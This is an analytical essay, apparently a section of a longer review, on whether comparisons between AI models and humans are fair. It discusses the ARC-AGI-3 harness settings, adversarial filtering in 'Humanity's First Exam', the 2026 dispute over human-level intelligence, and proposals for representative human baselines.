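At the benchmark's release in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* compared the share of games humans can solve, 100 percent, with the leading models' scores, which were below 1 percent. A consistent comparison would score people with the formula used for the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) did this and estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but it used gameplay logs that ARC Prize has published,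 so others can repeat the calculation. Even by this estimate, the gap in March was huge, since the best model scored 0.5 percent, although it was playing the harder private games.

The baseline is more demanding than "median player" suggests, because each level's median excludes people who never finished that level. ARC Prize first used an even stricter baseline, the second-best player on each level, but switched to the median after noticing that a lucky early choice could decide who came second. This change and a higher cap on level scores together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

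### One model, two scores

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, but Faisal points out that it did so only with a special test setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The two setups differ in their harness, the software that determines what input a model gets, which tools it can use and what it retains between moves. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. After every move, that harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings, so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized old material instead of losing it.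 On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that standard settings without provider-specific features keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of custom harnesses. Before the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a variant of one game without a custom harness, and 97.1 percent with one that Duke University researchers had built while working on a few other public games. On a different game, it scored zero with and without that harness. A high score can therefore reflect the harness builders' ingenuity, and may not carry over to another game.

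OpenAI's settings contain no strategies for these games, and OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products. They let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as every human player could already do. Under the standard harness, the model loses everything between moves except what is in its notes. Keeping the reasoning is therefore a fair accommodation in a comparison with people, because it removes a limit that people do not have. This is close in spirit to Firestone's guidelines.

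Letting a model keep its reasoning may be slightly too generous. ARC Prize's human participants had no scratch pad, whereas the model has something like a written record of every thought until the harness condenses it. People outside OpenAI can't read this record, so they can't check what the model carried forward.

More detailed results exist for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its best scores on the private games are 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapted one. The gap also depended on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed:

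| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When the model kept its memory, it hardly needed the extra effort. This suggests that the standard harness largely measured how well the model coped with forgetting, which may be worth knowing but is not what the benchmark's designers set out to test.

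The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws the opposite lesson from the same gap. The headline is right that a score depends on both the model and the setup, but a harness that contains no information about the games cannot have supplied the solutions. The objection is stronger against comparisons over time. The rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent reflects a change in both model and harness. With the standard harness for both models, the rise was from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

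ARC Prize now publishes both results. It says that the standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and that a future human-level AI should be able to cope with it. The first reason is sound. The second implies that a human-level AI should manage without something that every human participant had, and it is hard to see why it should.

In a third arrangement, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own programs. The model built maze solvers and tools that predicted the movements of patrolling guards. This was extra help that the people tested did not have, so ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of a model and its software.

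On the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. A model's 100 percent is therefore a far greater achievement than the 100 percent credited to people. But the model was more efficient only in moves. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

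### How filtering for failures changes a score

ARC-AGI's designers select puzzles that people can solve. Other designers also use adversarial filtering, in which they write many questions, try them on existing models and keep those that some model gets wrong.

Suppose three test-takers each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The designers keep only the 100 questions that one of them, model A, got wrong.

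| Test-taker | All 1,000 questions | The 100 that model A missed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0% |
| Model B | 90% | 90% |
| A person | 90% | 90% |

The person now appears to be much better than model A, though they did equally well on the full set. If the designers had instead kept only the questions that the person missed, the person would have scored zero. Model B's score does not drop in this example, but if it had missed half of the questions that model A missed, it would score 50 percent on the filtered test. Model A might also do much better on a second try, because the questions it missed through random slips are no harder for it than the others.

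*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very difficult academic questions, uses a filter of this kind. Its guide for reviewers warns that questions "which merely stump models are not necessarily high quality". *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), whose name plays on that of the earlier test, collects questions that should be easy for anyone, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

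The Google team began with widely shared social media posts about silly AI mistakes. It then wrote new questions of the same types and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple and relatable, and that a failure would be shocking. The team wrote several variants of each remaining question, with different names or a different layout, and a model had to get these wrong too.

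Kelly and colleagues then had four people answer each original question using only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and dropped any question that fewer than three of them got right. After an audit for ambiguous wording and wrong answers, 136 families of four questions remained.

People were right 80.3 percent of the time before these last two steps, and 90.8 percent of the time on the questions that survived. Part of that rise is an artefact, because the second figure uses the same answers that decided which questions to keep. If everybody had an 80 percent chance on every question, all four people would answer correctly on about 41 percent of the questions, and exactly three would on another 41 percent. On those questions alone, people would seem to be 87.5 percent accurate, although no question is easier than any other. The models, by contrast, answered the surviving questions afresh.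 A new group of people would probably score somewhat below 90.8 percent.

The selection of questions was less biased against the models than in the example with 1,000 questions, because 16 of the 18 models in the final comparison came out after the team had finished collecting questions. These models could have inherited weaknesses from their predecessors, but nobody had picked the questions to defeat them in particular. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time, and 12 of the 18 beat the human figure. That comparison is approximate because people saw only the original questions, while the models also saw the variants, which were about as hard for the models.

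### Sixteen right answers

The models look worse under the measure that Kelly and colleagues emphasize. A model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly four times, so one mistake in 16 answers fails the family. By this rule the five best models average 85.8 percent. Small differences grow quickly, as they did in the long Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when scored by family.

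People never faced this rule. Each person answered an original question once and saw none of its variants, which Kelly and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Their data nevertheless put rough bounds on how people would have done. Nobody can get 16 answers right without getting the first one right, so the human score could not have been above 90.8 percent. If every answer carried its own independent risk of a slip, it would have been

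0.908¹⁶ = about 21 percent

The true figure is probably well above 21 percent, because mistakes tend to cluster on particular questions. Claude Opus 5.5, which was about as accurate as people on single tries, scored 63.0 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4 percent, slightly more than the highest score people could get, though the difference is within the margin of error.

Kelly and colleagues offer a partial defence. When they kept only the 86 families whose original question all four people had solved, the models were just as inconsistent as before. The models are therefore unlikely to be failing because the questions are harder than they look. This doesn't show how consistent people are, though, because each person answered only one question per family.

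Testing people's consistency would take some care, because a person who sees the same picture of mugs four times will repeat the first answer, while a model starts every attempt with no memory of the last one. Researchers could spread the variants over several weeks and mix them with other questions. Until someone does this, the test can show that models are inconsistent on easy questions, but not that they are less consistent than people.

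### The case for tests that look for failures

The designers have good reasons for building tests like this. A test on which every model scores 99 percent no longer helps anyone choose between models or improve them. An average over ordinary questions can also hide a weakness that matters a great deal to anyone who wants to run a model thousands of times without supervision.

A collection of failures can also show developers what to fix. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, for example by miscounting objects. More reasoning did little to help with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score rose only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision questions, compared with 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and symbolic ones. People, by contrast, did best on vision and worst on mathematics and symbols. Three of four people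 also named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened, a mistake that would have been widely shared online if a chatbot had made it.

Kelly and colleagues note that the best models solve at least one question in nearly every family, and conclude that these models usually have the basic abilities but do not use them reliably. Firestone makes the same allowance for people when he separates competence from performance.

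ARC-AGI's designers want to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and they expect to need new tests as the gap shrinks. Tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines are the obvious place to look for it. But a test built to find the gap cannot measure the gap's size across everything people do, because the designers left out the tasks on which machines were already ahead.

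## The 2026 dispute over human-level intelligence

The disputes so far concerned particular abilities. In February 2026 four researchers from philosophy, computer science and linguistics drew a much broader conclusion in the journal Nature. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes, and argued that the answer is straightforward once we compare people and machines fairly. Their argument runs as follows:

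1. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. It takes breadth, meaning abilities in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance in them. There is no exact threshold, but people clearly have it and a pocket calculator clearly does not.
2. We conclude that other people have it from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.
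3. Current language models show comparable behaviour.
4. The remaining differences between people and models, such as having a body, have no bearing on general intelligence. Refusing to draw the same conclusion about models is therefore anthropocentric bias.

If all this is right, current models have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the main passages and includes replies from several philosophers.

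Chen and colleagues sort behavioural evidence into three tiers, Erika Johnson explains in an article for their university. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test, judges chat by text and guess whether they are talking to a person, and in a 2025 study they took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues credit current models with the first two tiers, and point out that we attribute general intelligence to individual people on much weaker evidence.

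The Turing test result is less impressive than it sounds, because the judges identified GPT-4.5 as human much more often than they did the real people. Success on the test evidently depends on something besides being human. Expert performance is better evidence, but the bar exam showed that a model's exam score may not predict its other abilities the way a person's would. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make this their main objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They also discount the first AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems had stayed open only through obscurity. That was reasonable in early 2026, but it does not apply to the famous unit distance conjecture, which a model disproved in May.

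### Hallucination, bodies and slow learning

A model "hallucinates" when it confidently states something false, such as the plot of a book that does not exist. Chen and colleagues reply that hallucination is becoming rarer, and that it would not rule out general intelligence because people also confidently assert false memories.

Psychologists can produce false memories on demand. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". Many later remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. People also readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Early and smaller language models often made the same mistake. Nobody concludes from these errors that people cannot remember or reason, so hallucination alone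 should not disqualify a model.

This doesn't make people and models equally reliable. One Daily Nous reader pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their knowledge ends, and doubted that a model can. Researchers could test this by comparing people's and models' stated confidence with their accuracy. The evidence in these sources is mixed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study in which models and people often agreed about which news sources were reliable, but when there was little evidence, the models gave confident verdicts while people withheld judgment. In the faux pas test, GPT-4 withheld judgment more than people did.

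Some critics argue that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues call this a bias that people apply only to AI. They argue that we would consider an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking lost none of his intelligence when he had to communicate almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

Hawking is a poor example, because he grew up with a working body. Will Conner also replied on Daily Nous that the usual argument is that an intelligent system must get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, not that it must have a human body. People who hold this view are often willing to call some molluscs intelligent, so the charge of anthropocentrism does not apply to them. But their requirement may not exclude language models. A model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar video game by trial and error is adapting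 to feedback, even though it has no body.

The last of these objections is that children learn from far less data than models do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but general intelligence presumably includes the ability to learn new things, and if both masters took up an unfamiliar game, most of us would expect the faster learner to do better.

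The relevant measure for this purpose is how quickly a finished model learns something new, which cannot be determined from its original training data. GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3 efficiently, at least with the adapted harness. This result supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion better than their chess example does, though they could not have cited it in February.

### Defining intelligence by human tasks

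Daniel Story, also writing on Daily Nous, noticed an apparent inconsistency. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks that people can do, but they call it anthropocentric when critics point to tasks that involve moving about and handling objects. Story wrote that the alien on the radio may be intelligent but does not have general intelligence as Chen and colleagues define it.

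They have a partial defence. Their definition covers "almost all" *cognitive* tasks, and a standard can be based on human performance without requiring every human trait. A driving test, for example, could base its pass mark on how competent people drive without requiring a self-driving car to have hands.

But this requires deciding which tasks are cognitive, and Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that Chen and colleagues never do. If "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence", their definition is circular. It also becomes too easy to satisfy, because a defender can dismiss any task that models fail as not cognitive. Catching a ball seems safe to leave out, but finding the way back through an unfamiliar building is harder to dismiss, since it takes memory and spatial reasoning as well as movement. Story's complaint therefore doesn't refute the argument,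 but Chen and colleagues do need to justify leaving out each human ability they exclude.

Their critics do not agree on a definition either. At least four are in play:

- Quattrociocchi and colleagues want to keep what they regard as the original meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is robust and flexible competence across many environments. They cite a 2007 definition by Legg and Hutter, who described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
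- Some companies and economists instead ask whether a system can do a large share of economically useful work. Chen and colleagues reject this, because profitability is at most a result of intelligence.
- Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.
- Psychologists use "general intelligence", or *g*, for whatever lies behind the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly conducted their own debate without reference to this work.

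The same system can meet one definition and not another. A model that solves hard problems in every field but has no lasting goals of its own might meet Chen and colleagues' definition but not Quattrociocchi and colleagues'. *g* is a pattern in the scores of a whole population, so no list of one model's achievements could establish it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse their opponents of weakening the definition until current models met it. They have a point about the history of the term, but their criteria include resistance to systematic failure. People also make systematic errors, as the Wason card task shows, so this criterion needs a threshold that ordinary people can reach.

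The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) finds a related slip in the Nature comment, from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Many people use "AGI" for machines far beyond human ability, although Chen and colleagues say they do not mean superintelligence. The post describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that the answer to the comment's title question is yes in one sense and no in another, which seems right.

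### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to defining intelligence by tasks at all. A hypothetical machine could store every possible typed conversation, with a sensible reply at each point, and respond by looking up the conversation so far. It would converse as well as an intelligent person but have no intelligence of its own. Ned Block made the best-known version of this argument in 1981.

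The table could never exist. Suppose, to pick a modest number, that a person can choose among a million sensible messages at each turn. A table for conversations of 20 turns would need at least

(10⁶)²⁰ = 10¹²⁰ entries

whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossibly large but replies that this is beside the point, because the example is about what "intelligent" means.

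Maudlin is right on that question. If the machine could exist, it would do every task that one can do through a keyboard and still lack intelligence, so doing the tasks is not the same as being intelligent. Chen and colleagues' definition therefore needs a condition on *how* the system does the tasks, and Millière and Rathkopf's requirement of a general method would be enough.

The lookup-table example weakens the inference from behaviour to intelligence much less. Smoke is good evidence of fire even though a smoke machine can produce it, and it would be better evidence if smoke machines were physically impossible. No lookup table of this kind can exist, so a system that seems intelligent cannot be one.

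Maudlin adds that language models now prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. Their limited size is weak evidence that they are intelligent, because a system far too small to store all its answers has to work some of them out. It might do so, however, with a large collection of narrow methods.

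### "Only one is a black box"

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between people and models for another reason. Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes and compare their outputs. According to Vannacci, only the human mind is a black box. We do not fully know how it works, and intelligence is our only explanation of what people do. Engineers built language models, however, and know their operating principle, the statistical optimization of token prediction. Vannacci considers this principle enough to explain the models' behaviour without adding intelligence.

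"Token prediction" is an incomplete description of the models of 2026. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* notes that models also learn from people's ratings of their answers, from criticizing their own answers against written principles, and from practising on problems with checkable solutions.

A more serious problem is that explaining a model's output as next-token prediction may not rule out intelligence. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that we can explain a person's action by what the person wanted or by what their neurons did, and most people accept both explanations. Predicting the next token can likewise be a reasoning task. To continue "2 + 2 =" correctly, a model has to do some arithmetic or remember the answer, and to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", it has to draw the conclusion or have seen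 it before. The training objective does not determine whether the model reasons or remembers.

For the same reason, knowing that a model was trained to predict tokens does little to predict how it will behave. Davinci-003 failed Ullman's altered stories, but one could say it was only predicting tokens whether it passed or failed. A more specific explanation, that the model was repeating the familiar plot, predicted that it would fail when Ullman made the bag transparent. Researchers could test that explanation against the rival one, that the model had a theory of mind. Similarly, evolution shaped people to leave descendants, but that does not explain how anyone proves a theorem or show whether they understand the proof.

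Building a system also does not guarantee that its builders understand it. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Sahin and colleagues had to experiment on a model's internal components to learn how it kept track of outdated beliefs, because they could not have inferred this from the training objective.

Vannacci's argument works better for reports of feelings than for correct solutions to new problems, which are harder to dismiss as products of training. A model trained on millions of descriptions of pain can produce another one whether or not it feels anything, so Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training plausibly accounts for such reports.

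### When origin is evidence

Maudlin has a better argument for treating people and models differently. Even with people, we do not judge by behaviour alone. If an examiner learns that a candidate had a phone under the desk, the same answers become much weaker evidence of what the candidate knows. Using such information is ordinary good reasoning, and Maudlin thinks the same is true of using the information that a machine produced the answers.

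Maudlin compares this to shopping. A quick look is normally enough to tell that something in a grocery store grew on a plant, but it would not be if we knew that many people had been making objects that look like fruit. Maudlin would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence than a computer with the same behaviour, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, so the distinction is not between humans and everything else.

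The Yale Review describes a case in which the origin of a system's performance was useful evidence. A neural network classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy, but it was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers had often appeared beside malignant lesions in its training images. Someone who knew this had good reason to trust the network's score less than a dermatologist's. The doubt was also specific enough to test, for example by cropping out the rulers.

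The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, gives another specific reason for doubt. Judges sometimes decide cases for political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions. A model trained on the opinions lacks this information, so Leiter predicts that it will decide cases by the formal rules, as law students do. Another commenter replied that this points to missing information more than to missing intelligence. The comparison with law students supports that reply, since they are generally considered intelligent.

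We can infer much less from the fact that engineers built the model than from the ruler. It is a reason to examine the model more closely, as the shopper would by cutting open the suspicious fruit. A critic who does so and still cannot say how the model might have got the answers without the ability has only a suspicion.

Philosophers have argued about origin in more detail when discussing consciousness. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that we should assume by default that sophisticated aliens are conscious, because humans would be implausibly lucky if they were conscious and such aliens were not. They do not extend this assumption to machines designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness. *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025), by contrast, argues that if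 no available evidence distinguishes a person from a perfect mimic, treating them differently is inconsistent.

A machine's origin in mimicry is a stronger reason to doubt that it is conscious than to doubt that it is intelligent, at least where others can check its results. Someone can imitate a person in pain perfectly without being in pain, but it is much harder to see how anyone could repeatedly imitate solving unsolved mathematical problems without solving them.

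### The same score with different odds

Bayes' rule shows how much difference a test-taker's background should make. Call test-takers "able" if they have the ability in question. Then

odds after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass if able) / P(pass if unable)

Suppose the odds are even that a child has the ability, and that able children pass 90 percent of the time while unable ones pass 5 percent of the time by luck. These figures are invented. A pass raises the odds to 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 to 1, so we can be about 95 percent confident that the child is able.

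Next, a model takes the same test, which it may have seen in training. An able model again passes 90 percent of the time, but an unable one passes 60 percent of the time because it often remembers the answers. After a pass, the odds that the model is able are 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 percent. The child and the model have the same score, and we started with the same opinion of both, but we are right to draw a weaker conclusion about the model.

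An awkward format can similarly make failure weaker evidence of inability. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", long a notorious problem for language models. A model may receive the word as three pieces, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. Suppose that such a format lowers the pass rate to 40 percent for able models and leaves it at 5 percent for unable ones. To interpret a failure, we compare how often able and unable test-takers fail. The odds that the child is able drop to 0.10 / 0.95, or about 10 percent confidence, while the odds for the model drop only to 0.60 / 0.95, or about 39 percent.

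| Test-taker (invented figures) | Able ones pass | Unable ones pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| Model that may know the test | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Model that finds the format awkward | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

Possible memorization mainly weakens the evidence from a model's passes, while an awkward format mainly weakens the evidence from its failures, so the two problems do not cancel out. Sceptics who discount a model's successes because it may have seen the test should still take its failures fairly seriously. Enthusiasts should consider the risk of memorization even if they excuse failures because of the format.

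Both sides have to justify their figures. If a critic can't explain why a model that lacks the ability would pass more often than a child who lacks it, the same 5 percent applies to both, and drawing a weaker conclusion about the model is a double standard. The critic's case also weakens when researchers write new questions, because this lowers the 60 percent figure.

More tests help only if they are independent. With the invented figures, the model would have to pass eight tests it may have seen before to justify as much confidence as one pass justifies in the child. In practice eight might not be enough, because a model that has memorized one published test has probably memorized others.

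One can also be more sceptical of machines from the start, as Ullman recommends for theory of mind. Suppose someone gives a model only a 10 percent chance of having the ability, or odds of 1 to 9. If the child's figures apply to a new test, passing it multiplies the odds by 18, which makes them 2 to 1. A second, independent pass raises them to 36 to 1, or 97 percent. Low starting odds are therefore compatible with an open mind unless they are zero, in which case no test result can change them.

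### Could any built mind qualify?

Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but that establishing it would require evidence that the "known generative mechanism alone" cannot fully account for a system's behaviour. It is hard to see how any machine could supply such evidence, because a working machine does what its mechanism makes it do. The better its builders understood it, the less intelligent it would appear by this standard. People could also fail the standard, since a complete neuroscience would account for their behaviour by a known mechanism.

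Vannacci could answer that people are exempt from this requirement because the concept of intelligence comes from them. But that answer distinguishes people by their role in defining the word, which makes it irrelevant whether people or machines are black boxes. A narrower, more reasonable requirement would call for evidence against particular unintelligent explanations, such as memorized answers or a ruler that gives away the answer, and a machine could meet it.

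Maudlin's argument does less to rule out artificial minds. He said that output alone could never be enough, but he claims only that the inference from output fails for present-day computers, given what we know about how they came about and how they work. Better knowledge of how a machine works could therefore count in its favour. Schwitzgebel and Pober also limit their argument, saying in a workshop talk (Pober and Schwitzgebel, 2024) that it does not apply to AI that does not rely on mimicry.

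Others rule out intelligent computers altogether. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system one would have to reproduce. This claim concerns mathematics and the brain, so it does not depend on how anyone interprets test scores. Feser argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, never to their meaning, and compares them to stage magicians. However good the tricks become, we know they are not real magic because we know what kind of methods magicians use.

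Feser treats this as a conceptual point that no behaviour could count against. In terms of Bayes' rule, he gives machine intelligence starting odds of zero. The comparison assumes that intelligence cannot arise from a mechanism that responds only to physical form. Many scientists would describe neurons as such a mechanism, so Feser needs a reason why brains are different. A reader asked on his blog whether there is any task that computers will never be able to do because it requires intelligence. Feser names no such task in the article and predicts only that better programs will give more convincing simulations.

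Buckner warned in 2021 that whenever an animal or a machine meets the agreed standard, a critic can interpret words such as "real" and "genuine" more strictly, until "genuine" intelligence means the best that people can do or even more. Buckner's example is critics who concluded that human thought goes beyond anything a computer could calculate, without evidence that people reliably perform such feats.

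The words are harmless if someone defines them and explains how to check whether they apply. Feser compares defining intelligence too broadly to defining gold as a yellow metal, which would let pyrite count as gold. But a miner can tell the two apart by weighing them, since gold is almost four times as dense, and the result does not depend on where the lump came from. Feser's own definition suggests comparable tests for intelligence, such as forming an unfamiliar concept and reasoning from it, but he has decided in advance that a computer's success would not count.

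## What the cases share and how baselines could be improved

The seven disputes have different subjects, but several share some of the same faults. In this table, a matched test is a later test or calculation that treated people and machines more alike on the disputed point.

| Dispute | Who the people were | What was unmatched | Whom it favoured | Did a matched test change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
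| Grammar | 80 native speakers | People pressed one of two keys, while models answered freely | People | Partly. With the same wording and two allowed answers, GPT-4 beat people, but the davinci models stayed near chance |
| Theory of mind | Nobody, for Ullman's altered stories | Ullman assumed that people would pass | People | Partly. In a later study, people also failed on half of the alterations |
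| Reasoning | Students and online participants for letter strings, nobody for the long puzzles | Only models had to list hundreds of moves without a mistake | People | Not known for the long puzzles. On letter strings, GPT-4 caught up with the help of a tool that people lacked |
| Memorization | 14 people for the new arithmetic problems, nobody for the small kiwis | Models may have trained on the old problems, and nobody gave people the kiwis | Models on the old problems, people on the kiwis | Partly. On new problems, some models did up to 8 percent worse, but the leading ones hardly dropped |
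| Professional exams | Bar candidates who had mostly failed before, 21 generalist doctors, volunteers on Reddit | A weak comparison group, or doctors without textbooks or colleagues | Models | Yes for the bar exam, where GPT-4 went from about the 90th percentile to the 62nd. Not known for diagnosis |
| Puzzle benchmarks | Panels of up to about ten people per puzzle | People pooled their successes, and the model lost its reasoning between moves | People | Yes. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent without its earlier reasoning and 100 percent with it |
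| Human-level AI | People in general | What each side accepted as evidence of intelligence | Depends on the argument | No single test could settle it |

In three of the rows, researchers made or invited a comparison with people but tested only the models. They ran the models many times, so the human side of the comparison was much weaker. Weak human baselines seem to be common. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 review of human baselines by Kevin Wei and colleagues found small or convenience samples, people and models answering different sets of questions, and scores given without their uncertainty.

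### Testing, scoring and inference

An asymmetry in testing is a difference in the task given to humans and AI systems or in the help they received, such as instructions, answer format, time or tools. Experiments are good at removing these differences because a researcher can change one condition and run the test again. Rakshit and colleagues did this and found that people's accuracy depended on whether they could reread a statement.

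Some test conditions are hard to match between people and AI models. Nobody can wipe a person's memory between four attempts at the same picture, or read the probability of a sentence directly from a person's brain. Correcting one difference can also introduce another. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 run programs, they also gave it room to write out its reasoning.

An asymmetry in scoring is a difference in how researchers turn answers into a number. It is often the easiest kind to correct, because it may need no new experiment. Martínez compared GPT-4's existing bar exam score with other groups of candidates. OpenAI applied the models' scoring formula to recordings of people playing ARC-AGI-3, and people's score fell from 100 percent to an average of 48. Both calculations were possible only because somebody had published enough of the human results. When nobody has collected the necessary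 answers, recalculation can only set limits on the result, as it did for people's consistency on *Humanity's First Exam*.

An asymmetry in inference means drawing different conclusions from the same score. Experiments can partly resolve it. New questions, like those Zhang and colleagues collected for school arithmetic, can test whether a model has memorized the answers, and looking inside the model can also help.

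No experiment can decide how reliable a system must be before we say it reasons, or whether "intelligence" should cover anything that responds only to the form of symbols. On these questions, people have to argue for their definitions and apply them to both humans and AI.

One study can have unequal standards in testing, scoring and inference. When GPT-4 took the bar exam, it received the essay questions one part at a time, which is a matter of testing. Its graders had not gone through the official training, and OpenAI compared its score with those of February candidates, which are both matters of scoring. Whether the score is evidence of GPT-4's skill with clients is a matter of inference, and correcting the percentile did not help answer that question.

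### Why the table is not a tally of who is unfair

The table can't show that critics of AI are inconsistent more often than enthusiasts. Most of its rows favour people, but all seven cases were included because somebody had contested them.

A list of known cases can be badly misleading about which side is unfair more often. Suppose that enthusiasts publish 1,000 comparisons, of which 100 are unfair, and critics publish 100, of which 20 are unfair. Critics are then unfair twice as often, in 20 percent of cases against 10. But if enthusiasts' claims attract more attention, other researchers might expose 30 of their unfair comparisons and only three of the critics'. The list would then contain ten times as many unfair comparisons by enthusiasts as by critics. If critics' claims attracted more attention instead, the same publications could produce a list made up mostly of critics' unfair comparisons.

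The tally also depends on how the cases are divided and classified. The grammar dispute counts as favouring people because of the answer format, but it could equally count as favouring models, since Hu and colleagues let models compare pairs of sentences while people had judged single ones. Splitting law from medicine would add a row that favours models. The two camps are also less distinct than the word "critic" suggests. Kosinski made his own test stricter until davinci-003 mostly failed it, and Ullman later wrote a paper with Jennifer Hu that found some merit on both sides.

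A fair count would start from a random sample of published comparisons. Raters would record each asymmetry and whom it favoured before learning which side the paper had taken. Kang and colleagues' audit of 101 benchmark reports shows that a survey on this scale is feasible, though it examined how well the reports described their human baselines. Deciding which asymmetries were justified would be hard, and raters would probably disagree for the same reasons researchers do.

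### A representative sample of adults

One way to avoid an unsuitable baseline is to choose the reference group before anyone sees the scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, proposes doing this for ten broad abilities, including perception, memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. It limits its representative sample to adults with at least an upper secondary education because many everyday tasks require knowledge that people acquire at school and develop fully only as adults.

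People and the machine would do the same tasks under the same conditions. For each ability, the researchers would then report the percentage of people in the sample that the machine outperforms. Together, these percentages would form a profile of the machine, which could be in the 95th percentile for memory and the 20th for social cognition.

Other parts of the protocol address problems from the seven disputes. The questions would stay private to prevent contamination, several formats would keep one awkward format from deciding the result, and an independent body would audit both the tasks and the scores. The protocol is still a plan, and the team writes that good tests are lacking for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking).

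Doctors and models were both barred from using reference books in the test of Microsoft's diagnostic system, so identical conditions would not have settled the argument about it. The DeepMind team recognizes a related problem with its plan to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, and to give people the same tools. If everyone can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, the test no longer measures memory. The team leaves this to be worked out for each test.

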